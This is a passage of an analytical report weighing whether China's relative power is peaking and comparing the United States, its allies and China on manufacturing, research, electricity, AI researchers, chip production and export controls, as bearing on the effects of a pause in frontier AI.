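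Even by Brands and Beckley's account, the immediate cause of war in both cases was a military balance that would worsen within a few years. Japan's growth had slowed two decades before Pearl Harbor. The cases are therefore better evidence that a country is dangerous when its military position is about to worsen than that slow economic growth leads to war.

### Whether China's leaders expect to decline

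A country's leaders act on the decline they expect, regardless of its statistics. Pei found that Chinese officials mostly ignored the peak China thesis until 2023. In March 2024 the government began a campaign against the thesis, and Xi told American business leaders that the Chinese economy would not peak. Officials named many of the same problems as Brands and Beckley but argued that a better-educated workforce and a huge domestic market would outweigh them.

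Pei acknowledges that Xi could hardly agree, since that would amount to admitting failure. But the officials' detailed plans for the next decade are at least consistent with real confidence. CFR reports that one dissenter in China, Yan Xuetong, a leading scholar of international relations, expects the gap with the United States to widen over the coming decade.

Scobell and He (2026) argue in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong* that both sides of the debate count China's capabilities and neglect its intentions. From official documents and speeches, they infer that China's leaders feel secure in the short term but worry more about the medium and long term. This partly fits the peaking theory. But they also describe a government that mainly wants to stay in power and usually reacts to what it sees as American provocation, which makes a planned gamble on war less likely.

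### Bremmer, Campbell and Doshi

The political scientist Ian Bremmer debated Beckley and set out both sides in GZERO Media's *Has China's power peaked?* He accepts that China faces serious problems and may never overtake the United States, but he denies that its power has peaked. He notes that its economy still grows faster than America's, and argues that raising the retirement age, improving rural schools and moving workers out of farming could put off the worst effects of ageing for at least 10 to 15 years. He also counts alliances as evidence against a peak, arguing that countries form groups such as AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, because they expect Chinese power to keep growing.

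Part of Bremmer's argument has held up well. China has kept growing faster than the United States in real terms, and it began raising the retirement age in 2025. But Bremmer also cited IMF projections that China's GDP would reach about 87 per cent of America's by 2027 and catch up around 2030. The IMF now expects less than 70 per cent in 2027. Its projections therefore no longer support the claim that China is about to overtake the United States, though Bremmer's narrower point, that China has not yet peaked, still holds when GDP is measured at purchasing power parity.

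Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state, and Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, go further. Foreign Affairs' *Why America Shouldn’t Underestimate Chinese Power* (2025) reports that they think American analysts have swung from exaggerating China's rise to dangerously underestimating its strength. Doshi argues that China can slow economically and still become more formidable. Its housing slump, for instance, has led the state to redirect lending to industry, which wastes a lot of money but makes Chinese manufacturers more competitive.

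The trade dispute of 2025 is their best evidence. Scobell and He write that the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 per cent in April, expecting China to give in. China answered with its own tariffs and with restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. The two governments agreed a truce in October. Doshi says in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale* that the restrictions forced the United States to retreat on parts of its trade and export control policy. A country with 11 per cent, or even 45 per cent, of America's net power should not have been able to force such a retreat. Control of one essential material gave China leverage that no measure of total power captures. That leverage could weaken because other countries now have a strong reason to build their own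 refineries.

Some of Doshi's other evidence is less convincing. He notes that China makes 13 times as much steel as the United States and 20 times as much cement. But the older composite index put China ahead in 1995 because it relied heavily on steel production, and demand for cement reflects a construction boom that has ended.

Doshi calculates that the United States and its main partners, including the European Union, Japan and India, together have more than twice China's GDP at PPP and spend more than twice as much on defence. He and Campbell call this combined capacity "allied scale". China has passed the United States on several measures, but it remains well behind the coalition if the members act together. Campbell and Doshi therefore do not conclude that the democracies are losing.

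### How the predictions have fared

Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, predicted in 2020 a "Chinese decade" rather than a Chinese century. He expected China to be at its strongest and the United States to be in the most danger during the 2020s, after which the balance would improve for America. He reviewed this forecast in a May 2026 column, which appeared in the Miami Herald's *Is America in Decline and China Rising?* (2026).

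Douthat had expected China to gain from handling the pandemic better than the United States, and he now says that this was wrong, because long lockdowns damaged China's economy and society. Other parts of his forecast held up, since the United States has been under pressure around the world and China has a large industrial advantage. He doubts that the American lead in frontier AI is a clear military advantage while China builds far more robots, ships and drones. He also points out that China's GDP, measured in dollars, came closest to America's in 2021 and that its birth rate has fallen much faster than expected. He still bets that Chinese power is peaking "now or soon".

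The evidence he chose favours that verdict, because the 2021 date holds only at market exchange rates.

Brands and Beckley's main prediction remains untested. Beckley told Tufts Now (2022) that China had a window of opportunity to attack Taiwan "this decade". China has not attacked, but the decade has four years left. Even if the decade ends without an attack, the forecast will be hard to refute, because it is about temptation, and China may have been tempted but held back.

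Supporters of Brands and Beckley's argument think the danger has grown. Russell Howard, a retired American general, writes in *Is China a Peaked Power?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that China's leaders face a "use it or lose it" choice. He argues that they have a better opportunity than Brands and Beckley foresaw, because the war with Iran has used up American precision missiles and interceptors that will take years to replace. Douthat also worries about American stockpiles, but he thinks Chinese overconfidence may keep the peace, since leaders who are sure that the United States is declining have reason to wait.

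Rhodium Group's *China's Moment of Weakness* forecasts that China's economic troubles will make it struggle to keep modernising its armed forces, and describes this as an opportunity for the United States. That conflicts with the peaking theory, which depends on China being worried about its economy but still militarily strong. If the slowdown is already limiting military spending, the dangerous period may be shorter than Brands and Beckley think.

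### What a peak would mean for a pause

Even if China's relative power peaks around 2030, a pause would have to last a long time to favour the democracies. If China's economy gains 1.6 per cent a year on America's for four years from 2026 and then loses 1 per cent a year, it would rise from 66 per cent of the size of America's at market exchange rates to about 70 per cent by 2030, and would not fall back to 66 per cent until 2036. A pause of two to five years starting at the end of 2026 would therefore finish when China was close to its strongest. Only a pause of more than ten years would leave the United States in a stronger relative position than at the start.

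The break-even length is roughly

T = t × (1 + g ÷ d)

where t is the number of years until the peak, g is China's yearly gain before it and d its yearly loss afterwards. If China lost only 0.5 per cent a year after 2030, the break-even point would move to about 17 years. This is why the date of the peak alone does not settle whether delay helps. A slow decline takes a long time to undo even a few years of gains.

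If China's relative power has not peaked, a longer pause hurts the United States more. Moyer and colleagues' main forecast implies that China's power on the DiME index is now about 60 per cent of America's and would slightly exceed it after 20 years. Their growth assumptions make this close to a worst case for the United States. In Campbell and Doshi's view, the outcome depends more on whether America keeps its partners than on how long the pause lasts, because losing them would weaken it more than decades of unfavourable growth.

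The peaking-power theory also bears on the risk of war during a pause. A pause beginning now would cover the late 2020s, when Brands and Beckley think China is most likely to attack Taiwan. On their reasoning, though, continuing to race could be more dangerous. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to build AI that would give it permanent military superiority, they would expect a far sharper decline than ageing or debt could cause. The Lowy Institute's *China and the sleeping giant theory of American power* makes the general point that China has more reason to be patient while it expects to keep rising than if it thinks it is near its peak. A pause that kept the United States from pulling further ahead could give China less reason to risk war.

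A long pause might make China's relative power peak sooner. Douthat thinks Chinese power will fade unless technology changes the world radically, for example if AI and robots take over an extraordinary share of work. More capable AI would also help the ageing democracies, but China would have more lost workers to replace. If a pause delayed automation on that scale by 20 years, China would lose most of those workers before the automation arrived.

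## Manufacturing, research and electricity

GDP shows roughly how much a country could spend on AI. Its factories, laboratories, power stations and trained workforce determine more closely what it can build, and all of these would keep growing during a pause in frontier AI. China matches or leads the United States on most of these measures, but several have little to do with AI, and China's lead often disappears when America's allies are included.

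### Manufacturing

Statisticians measure manufacturing by value added, which is what factories sell minus what they pay other firms for materials, parts and services. This avoids counting a car engine twice, once when its maker sells it and again as part of the car. Scoop's *China* reported in 2010 that China had just passed Japan and had 15.6 per cent of the world total, compared with 19 per cent for the United States. According to official figures in Xinhua's *China accounts for 30 pct of global manufacturing output* (2022), China's share rose from 22.5 per cent in 2012 to 30 per cent in 2021.

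At market exchange rates, China's share has barely changed since then. But Chinese prices have fallen relative to American ones, so a constant share in dollars means China makes a growing share of the world's actual goods. The United States and the European Union each make roughly 16 or 17 per cent. Adding Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Taiwan brings the rich democracies' share to about 45 per cent, still well above China's.

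The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) projected in 2024 that China would have 45 per cent of world manufacturing by 2030, up from 6 per cent in 2000. That looks too high. China's share would reach only 40 per cent in 2030 even if it had kept growing after 2021 as fast as in the previous nine years, and measured in dollars it has not kept growing.

Industries that spend heavily on research, such as electronics, aircraft and medicines, matter more for technology than clothing or furniture. China's value added in these industries was 2.4 trillion dollars in 2024, double the 2012 figure, according to NCSES, the American government's statistical agency for science and engineering. The agency's totals imply about 1.6 trillion for the United States and 1.35 trillion for the European Union, so their combined output is still larger than China's. The United States remains the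 largest producer of aerospace machinery, medical instruments, pharmaceuticals and weapons.

China is also automating quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, up from 51 per cent the year before, while installations fell in the United States, Germany and Italy. Forecasts of factory employment are therefore a poor guide to output. The Center for Global Development in Washington, for example, forecast that China's share of the world's manufacturing jobs would rise to 43 per cent by 2050 (The Jakarta Post, 2023).

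Few factories other than chip plants contribute to training AI models. Manufacturing becomes important once advanced AI exists, because a country that uses AI to design drones or robots still has to make them.

### Research spending

Research and development (R&D) spending is what a country's companies, universities and governments spend on creating new knowledge and products. Measured at purchasing power parity (PPP), China passed the United States in 2024, spending 102 per cent of the American total (OECD, 2026). Each country spent about a trillion dollars. At market exchange rates, China spent about half as much as the United States, up from 44 per cent in 2014 and 8 per cent in 2004.

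Even the comparison at PPP is uncertain, because it assumes that 3.5 yuan buy as much research in China as a dollar buys in the United States. If the true figure is 4 yuan, as the price estimates for 2020 suggest, China spent 90 to 95 per cent as much as the United States. These estimates also cover the whole economy and were not designed to compare researchers' wages or the cost of laboratory equipment.

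American R&D spending grew by 3.4 per cent in 2024 after inflation, and Japan's and South Korea's grew by more than 5 per cent, but the European Union's grew by only 0.4 per cent. Government research budgets are weaker, and the OECD reports that the American one fell by 7.9 per cent in 2025. Companies fund three quarters of American R&D, which limits the effect of that fall, but the federal government is the largest funder of basic research.

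Company R&D spending is also shifting in China's favour. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, compared American and Chinese firms' R&D spending in nine advanced sectors, adjusting for the size of each economy (ITIF 2026). On this measure, American firms led in eight sectors in 2014 but had lost the lead in four of them by 2024.

Countries that spend equally on research as a whole can spend very different amounts on AI. According to Fortune, private investment in AI in 2025 was 285.9 billion dollars in the United States and 12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The true gap is smaller because these figures leave out state funding, which matters more in China, but that funding would have to be very large to close a gap of this size.

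### Papers, citations and the ASPI tracker

China has also overtaken the United States in published science. In 1980 American authors wrote 60 per cent of the papers in top journals. By 2022 the American share was about 25 per cent, level with the European Union's, and China's was over 35 per cent, according to ITIF, which cites work by the economists Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao. Down To Earth's *China surpasses US in research spending* dates China's lead in the most-cited 1 per cent of papers to 2019. Xinhua's *Nature Index* (2026) reports that China's output in the Nature Index, which counts papers in selective journals, rose by 22.4 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and that no other country in the top ten increased its output by as much as 10 per cent.

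The average American paper still has more influence. NCSES found that in 2022 American papers were more likely than Chinese ones to be among the most highly cited in several fields, including computer science. China received 74 per cent of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States 12 per cent. But American AI patents granted since 2010 have attracted 52 per cent of all later citations, compared with 30 per cent for Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. Inventors tend to cite patents from their own country, so citations are an imperfect measure of quality too.

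The most widely quoted ranking is the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. For each of 74 technologies, ASPI takes the most-cited 10 per cent of papers from the past five years and counts how many come from each country. China leads in 69 technologies in the edition covering 2021 to 2025, up from 66 a year earlier, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*. In an earlier edition covering 64 technologies, the United States led in 60 in 2003–2007, and China led in 57 in 2019–2023 (Coughter summarises the change).

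ASPI also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a technology. It rates the risk as high if the leading country publishes more than three times as many of these papers as the next country and has at least eight of the ten best institutions. China now meets both conditions in 41 technologies, including machine learning.

A country can lead in published research without leading in working technology. ASPI accepts this and says that the research intensity it measures points to a country's future level, not its present one. Two of its results show how wide the gap between research and technology can be. Iran ranks above the United States in smart materials and biofuels. China took the lead in natural language processing, the field that produced language models, but the strongest language models still come from American companies. Those companies publish little of their best work, so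 a count of papers misses much of what they know.

Anyone can read published research, so "monopoly" is also a misleading word for it. A Chinese lead in open papers would help American developers during a pause as well as Chinese ones. The tracker is better evidence that China is training very large numbers of capable scientists, who will be hard to match in ten years.

### Electricity

China used 10,573 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and the United States 4,536, according to figures from the energy think tank Ember in Switchgear Magazine. China's consumption rose by 503 TWh that year, equal to 11 per cent of US consumption. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts. If they all ran at full power all year, they would use about 260 TWh, roughly half of the increase in China's consumption.

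Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) shows that new solar and other low-carbon sources more than covered the growth in China's electricity demand in 2025, so its fossil generation fell by 56 TWh, the first fall since 2015. Demand growth is slowing, however, from 6.7 per cent in 2024 to 5 per cent in 2025.

American electricity demand hardly grew between the mid-2000s and the early 2020s, so utilities and equipment makers had little reason to expand. Data centres then arrived faster than the grid could serve them. A new power station or a large new customer often waits several years for a connection, transmission lines need permission from many authorities, and gas turbine manufacturers have large backlogs of orders. One stopgap is to keep old plants open. Coal generation rose in the United States in 2025, partly because federal policy slowed the closure of coal plants, as IEA's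 *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* explains.

In China, state-owned companies build power stations and long-distance transmission lines ahead of demand, and the main limit on AI data centres is the supply of advanced chips. China can use spare electricity to run larger numbers of less efficient chips, but it still needs enough chips to run.

A pause could help the United States by giving it time to build more power stations. A station that takes five years to plan and build would be ready for a data centre that opens after a five-year pause, but not for one that needs power next year. This benefit depends on companies continuing to order power while they cannot train better models. If the pause made them cancel their data centres, utilities would probably cancel the power stations as well.

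### Where AI researchers train and work

NeurIPS, the largest academic conference on AI, accepts only about a quarter of submitted papers. The think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of authors at the 2019 and 2022 conferences, and The Economist did the same for a sample of 600 papers from 2025.

| Authors at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
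| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| Stayed in China, of those with a first degree from there | about a third | 58% | 68% |

The Economist calculates that China could have twice as many leading researchers as the United States in 2028 if the trend continues. But China's share of leading researchers rose by 17 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and by only 9 in the next three years. If that rise slowed again by the same proportion, and the decline in the American share did too, the ratio in 2028 would be about 1.6 to one.

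The figures probably overstate China's position at the frontier. Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion, and Chinese companies publish more openly, while many of the best American researchers work in laboratories that keep their methods secret. But China no longer depends on foreign training. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that surprised Western developers in January 2025, had a foreign degree.

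Few of the Chinese researchers already in the United States have left. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 Chinese-born authors who had worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there and ten had moved to China. Those ten include Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers. More recently, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent (KrASIA, *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*).

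The United States is having trouble recruiting researchers from abroad. Stanford HAI finds that net migration of AI authors and inventors to the country fell by 92 per cent between 2022 and 2025. The dataset excludes researchers in China, so the decline reflects fewer arrivals or more departures among people from elsewhere. Students on temporary visas earned 61 per cent of American doctorates in computer science in 2024. About three quarters of foreign students who earn doctorates in science and engineering are still in the country five years later, so a fall in student numbers now would reduce the supply of researchers well into the 2030s. The number of foreign students on master's courses in science and engineering fell by 24 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

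### Ding's argument about adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks most of these measures track the wrong thing. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argues that analysts give too much weight to who invents a technology and too little to its adoption throughout the economy, which he calls "diffusion".

Ding's theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which can raise productivity in almost every industry. In an interview that Kuo published as *Transcript* (2025), Ding describes three historical cases: the first and second industrial revolutions and the competition between the United States and Japan in computing. In each, several advanced countries produced important inventions, but the country that came out ahead had trained large numbers of ordinary engineers,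 who could put the technology to use far from where it began.

Ding draws part of his evidence on China from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a collection of national indicators. China's average rank was about 14th on the indicators he classes as innovation, but only about 47th on those for adoption. Chinese businesses were also slow to take up cloud computing and industrial software. He compares China with the Soviet Union after the Second World War, which had excellent scientists but was slow to use their work in ordinary industry.

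Some of the evidence that China is slow to adopt technology now looks dated. China installs more than half the world's industrial robots and gets 22 per cent of its electricity from wind and solar power, compared with an OECD average of 20 per cent. Mohit Kumar, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, told Fortune that China is winning the technology contest partly because it uses AI more widely.

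Robots and solar panels don't refute Ding's claim, however, because robots are concentrated in a few industries, such as cars and electronics, and state-backed companies can install solar panels without much help from the rest of the economy. Today's AI models mostly do office work and programming, and China is weaker in the industries that depend on such work. It produces 11 per cent of the world's research-intensive services, such as software, compared with 43 per cent for the United States. Ding's claim is therefore most doubtful for factories and still plausible for the work that current AI models do.

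In a South China Morning Post interview reproduced in *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding expects a "diffusion marathon" in which countries adopt AI over decades. If he is right, a short pause should matter less than most people assume. Companies could keep adopting existing models during the pause, and the country that did so best would gain. But his cases are all technologies that people had to learn to use. They would be a poor guide to AI that could do its own research and run factories, the kind that believers in a decisive advantage expect.

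### Pooling the allies

The next table compares China with the United States alone and then with the United States and the European Union together. Figures are rounded to the nearest 5 per cent.

| China as a percentage of | United States | United States and EU |
|---|---|---|
| R&D spending at PPP, 2024 | 100 | 65 |
| R&D spending at market exchange rates, 2024 | 50 | 35 |
| Research-intensive manufacturing, 2024 | 150 | 80 |
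| Papers in top journals, 2022 | 140 | 70 |
| NeurIPS authors by workplace, 2025 | 120 | 90 |
| Electricity use, 2025 | 235 | 145 |

Adding the EU puts the democracies ahead on every measure except electricity, and adding more allies widens the lead. The whole OECD spends 2.3 times as much on research as China at purchasing power parity. Britain, South Korea, Canada, Switzerland, Australia, Japan and Israel together have almost 1,000 of the NeurIPS authors in The Economist's count, which brings the democratic total to about 3,300, compared with 2,150 in China. The two sides are nearly level on electricity when Japan, South Korea, Canada, Britain and Australia are included.

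India would add less to the democracies' weight than its size suggests. It ranks among the top five countries in 56 of the 74 technologies ASPI tracks and has the second-largest number of AI authors and inventors in Stanford HAI's data, which exclude China. But only 28 of the NeurIPS authors work in India.

These totals only mean something if the countries work together, and recent American policy has made this harder. The United States has imposed tariffs on its allies and shown that it can cut them off from frontier AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models everywhere. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access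 without warning.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, but also to build regional capability and keep open models, many of them Chinese, as a fallback. Allies that follow this advice will spend some of their money and talent on reducing their dependence on the United States. Allies are also pooling research among themselves. Australia is negotiating to join Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund, which already includes several non-EU countries.

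Democracies can pool some resources even when their governments are not on friendly terms. American companies buy chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines because it is profitable, and researchers in Toronto or Zurich can work for American laboratories. Such trade has survived the tariffs so far. Joint efforts that governments must direct, such as sharing computing capacity or placing American data centres where allies have spare electricity, require much more trust. The democracies' actual weight therefore lies between the American figures and the pooled ones. For research and manufacturing, it is probably nearer the pooled figures, because most of that pooling happens through private trade. For electricity, it is nearer the American figures.

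### Changes over five and ten years

Electricity is the clearest case of a trend in China's favour. If Chinese consumption grew by 4 per cent a year, it would rise by about 2,300 TWh in five years, half of what the United States uses now, and by about 5,100 TWh in ten, more than the United States uses now. If American consumption grew by 2.5 per cent a year over the same period, China's would rise from 2.3 times America's to 2.5 times in five years and 2.7 times in ten. After a pause, China can turn extra power into AI capability only as fast as it can obtain chips to use it.

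China's R&D spending will probably keep gaining on America's. If both countries kept spending the same share of GDP on research, China's spending would reach about 110 per cent of America's at PPP in five years and nearly 120 per cent in ten. This assumes that GDP grows as the IMF forecasts and that China's growth lead is somewhat smaller after 2031. China now spends 2.7 per cent of GDP on research and the United States 3.4 per cent. If China also closed that gap within ten years, its spending would approach 150 per cent of America's. The United States and its allies together have a wider margin. Even if China's research spending grew by 7 per cent a year and the OECD's by 2.6 per cent, the OECD would still spend almost 1.9 times as much as China after five years and 1.5 times as much after ten. Most of this money goes to fields such as medicine and engineering, so it affects AI slowly and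 indirectly.

Manufacturing also favours China over both periods, though probably by less than UNIDO projected. Manufacturing outside the chip industry adds little to AI capability.

The shift in AI researchers is the most important of these trends for AI, because a skilled team with enough chips can produce a competitive model within a year or two. Over five years, the shift favours China. A ten-year forecast is much harder, because American visa policy could change and the students who will matter most have not yet chosen where to study. A pause could also cause researchers to move. If only the United States paused, some who wanted to keep working at the frontier would leave for countries where they could.

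## AI chips and computing capacity

China has more leading AI researchers than the United States and uses more than twice as much electricity, but it has far fewer advanced chips. Chips determine a country's "compute", the processing capacity for training and running AI models. Democracies have a larger lead in compute than on any other measure, and compute changes much faster than population or output. According to the *AI chips* dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that pace, it would grow about sixfold during a two-year pause.

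AI chips differ widely in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the compute of one Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022.

### The supply chain

Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on discs of silicon called wafers. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines. American and Japanese companies, such as Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, make many of the other chipmaking tools.

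Nvidia designs chips but pays TSMC in Taiwan to make them. According to Insurance Journal (2026), TSMC earns 70 per cent of the revenue of the world's foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs), and Taiwan produces 62 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, which do calculations. Taiwan's share of the leading AI chips is close to 100 per cent, according to the security publication Lawfare.

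A logic chip can only work as fast as data reaches it. AI chips therefore need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips joined to the logic chip by thousands of tiny wires. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, dominate the HBM market, and the American company Micron is also a supplier. Most finished AI chips go to data centres in the United States.

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States are all democracies in V-Dem's classification. Together they control every advanced stage of production, though no single country controls them all. The United States could not make Nvidia's chips in quantity without Taiwan, and Taiwan could not make them without Dutch machines.

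China controls some of the simpler stages. It makes about half of the world's printed circuit boards, which almost all electronic devices need. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), a report by a commission that advises the US Congress, warns that losing this supply would probably shut down American electronics production in several sectors. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the usual focus on chips overstates US strength because it leaves out raw materials, components and the devices that will run AI. This is a fair objection to treating compute as a measure of overall AI strength, but other countries could probably expand circuit board production much sooner than China could learn to make EUV machines.

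### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips, under the name Ascend. Epoch AI uses Huawei as a stand-in for the Chinese industry and estimates the company's output from its supply of memory, currently the main limit on production. To do this, Epoch AI adds up the memory from each source and calculates how many chips that memory could support.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
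|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI then divides each chip's speed by that of an H100, which gives an average of about 0.6 for Huawei's chips and about 3.9 for Nvidia's. Huawei therefore produces 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Somala and Bye (2026) write in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with a seventh of the performance, which amounts to roughly 25 times less compute.

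The smuggling figures are speculative, because Epoch AI infers them partly from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. But even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei produces only 6 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

The comparison also uses theoretical speeds, and Huawei's software is much less mature, so its real disadvantage in training is probably larger. Its disadvantage is smaller in some work that depends on how fast data moves in and out of memory, such as generating a model's answers. Epoch AI calculates that the best Ascend and Nvidia's B300 may offer about the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them, up to 8,192 in one system, but it has not published the figures needed to judge how well these systems perform.

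Comparing whole countries would not close the gap. Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of the AI compute that China produces, so the other Chinese firms add roughly a quarter to Huawei's total. Google's chips alone add much more to the American total. Broadcom, which helps produce them, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei makes in a year.

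### China's prospects to 2030

Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both chip performance and total production. Huawei plans large improvements, but Nvidia is improving too, and Epoch AI expects the gap between their best chips to widen from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts a gap of 17 times for that year.

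Lithography explains much of the difference in performance. Without EUV machines, SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, has to make fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older equipment. This is slower, costs more and produces more faulty chips. TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC. Epoch AI expects that advantage to last until at least 2030 and does not expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

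Production depends more on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By the end of 2026, Chinese companies will probably have used up the foreign HBM they stockpiled before American controls took effect. If Huawei then used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as it could get at home would raise Huawei's output to only about 11 million.

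China's memory industry is growing quickly, however. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and may reach 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, on very optimistic assumptions about further growth. That would still be less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output in 2028.

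Huawei hopes to get around its lithography problem by stacking layers of logic on top of one another. It wants its best chips to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, a target that TSMC expects to reach two or three years sooner with ordinary flat chips. Stacking is much harder for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are larger. If faults occur at random, the share of working chips falls exponentially with area:

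share of working chips = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of faults per unit of area and A is the chip's area. In Epoch AI's example, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres works 70 per cent of the time. At the same fault rate, a chip of 800 square millimetres works only 12 per cent of the time. A two-layer stack needs both layers to work, so about half of the phone stacks succeed but only about 1 per cent of the large ones. Huawei therefore plans to practise on phones and does not expect to stack an Ascend chip until 2030.

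The Chinese government wants domestic chips in its data centres well before then. It has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centres in which 80 per cent of the chips would be Chinese (report linked from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). The supply of chips is likely to be a bigger obstacle than money. If Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2028 output is right, there would be too few chips to fill such a network quickly.

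### Installed compute and spending

China has more compute than its own chip production would provide because its companies have bought and smuggled many Nvidia chips. The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. It is based on customs records and production data. The American lead in installed compute is therefore about seven to one, less than Parrack's figure of nine to one. Estimates from 2025 ranged between five to one and ten to one.

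China's total AI computing capacity is uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents.

China's official figures are lower. According to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), China reported 788 exaflops of AI compute in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s at the same numerical precision. The market research company IDC projected 2,782 exaflops by 2028, or about 2.8 million H100s. Nvidia now ships that much compute in about six weeks.

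Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents and a cost of 6.4 billion dollars. Its capacity is 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI estimated how much power the Horinger chips could use from satellite photographs of the site's cooling equipment, and combined this with company statements and data on Huawei's chips.

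In August 2024, the world's largest AI data centre was a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached that size two years later. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The largest American site passed that size between September 2024 and February 2025, so Horinger would be about three years behind. China could build larger data centres elsewhere, but each one would take chips that other sites also need.

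American companies are spending far more than Chinese ones. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about 740 billion dollars in 2026, much of it on AI data centres, compared with about 410 billion in 2025. China's entire 295-billion-dollar plan is less than these four companies would spend in five months at the 2026 rate. Huawei expected about 12 billion dollars in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*.

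Spending cannot keep growing this fast for long. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that the capital spending of these four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. Investors might become less willing to fund data centres if a pause prevented companies from training better models, so the American lead in compute depends partly on what investors expect from a pause.

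### How export controls work

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The controls also cover many foreign products made with American technology, which gives the US government some power over Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies.

| Link | Main suppliers | Controls affecting China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands | No EUV machines |
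| Other chipmaking tools | United States, Japan, Europe | Many restrictions, but few on the tools for bonding chips together |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | Foundries must check who is ordering advanced AI chips |
| Memory | South Korea, United States | No HBM without a licence |
| Finished chips | United States | Best chips banned; case-by-case licences for the older H200 |
| Remote access | Data centres worldwide | Licences for sites serving Chinese companies on a large scale |

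Controls on lithography limit how good Chinese chips can be, and controls on memory limit how many China can make. Controls on finished chips and remote access stop Chinese companies from making up the shortfall abroad.

US policy on AI chip exports has changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to create a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in January 2026 it began to consider licences for sales of the H200 to China. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, applicants must show that the exports will not reduce the supply for American customers.

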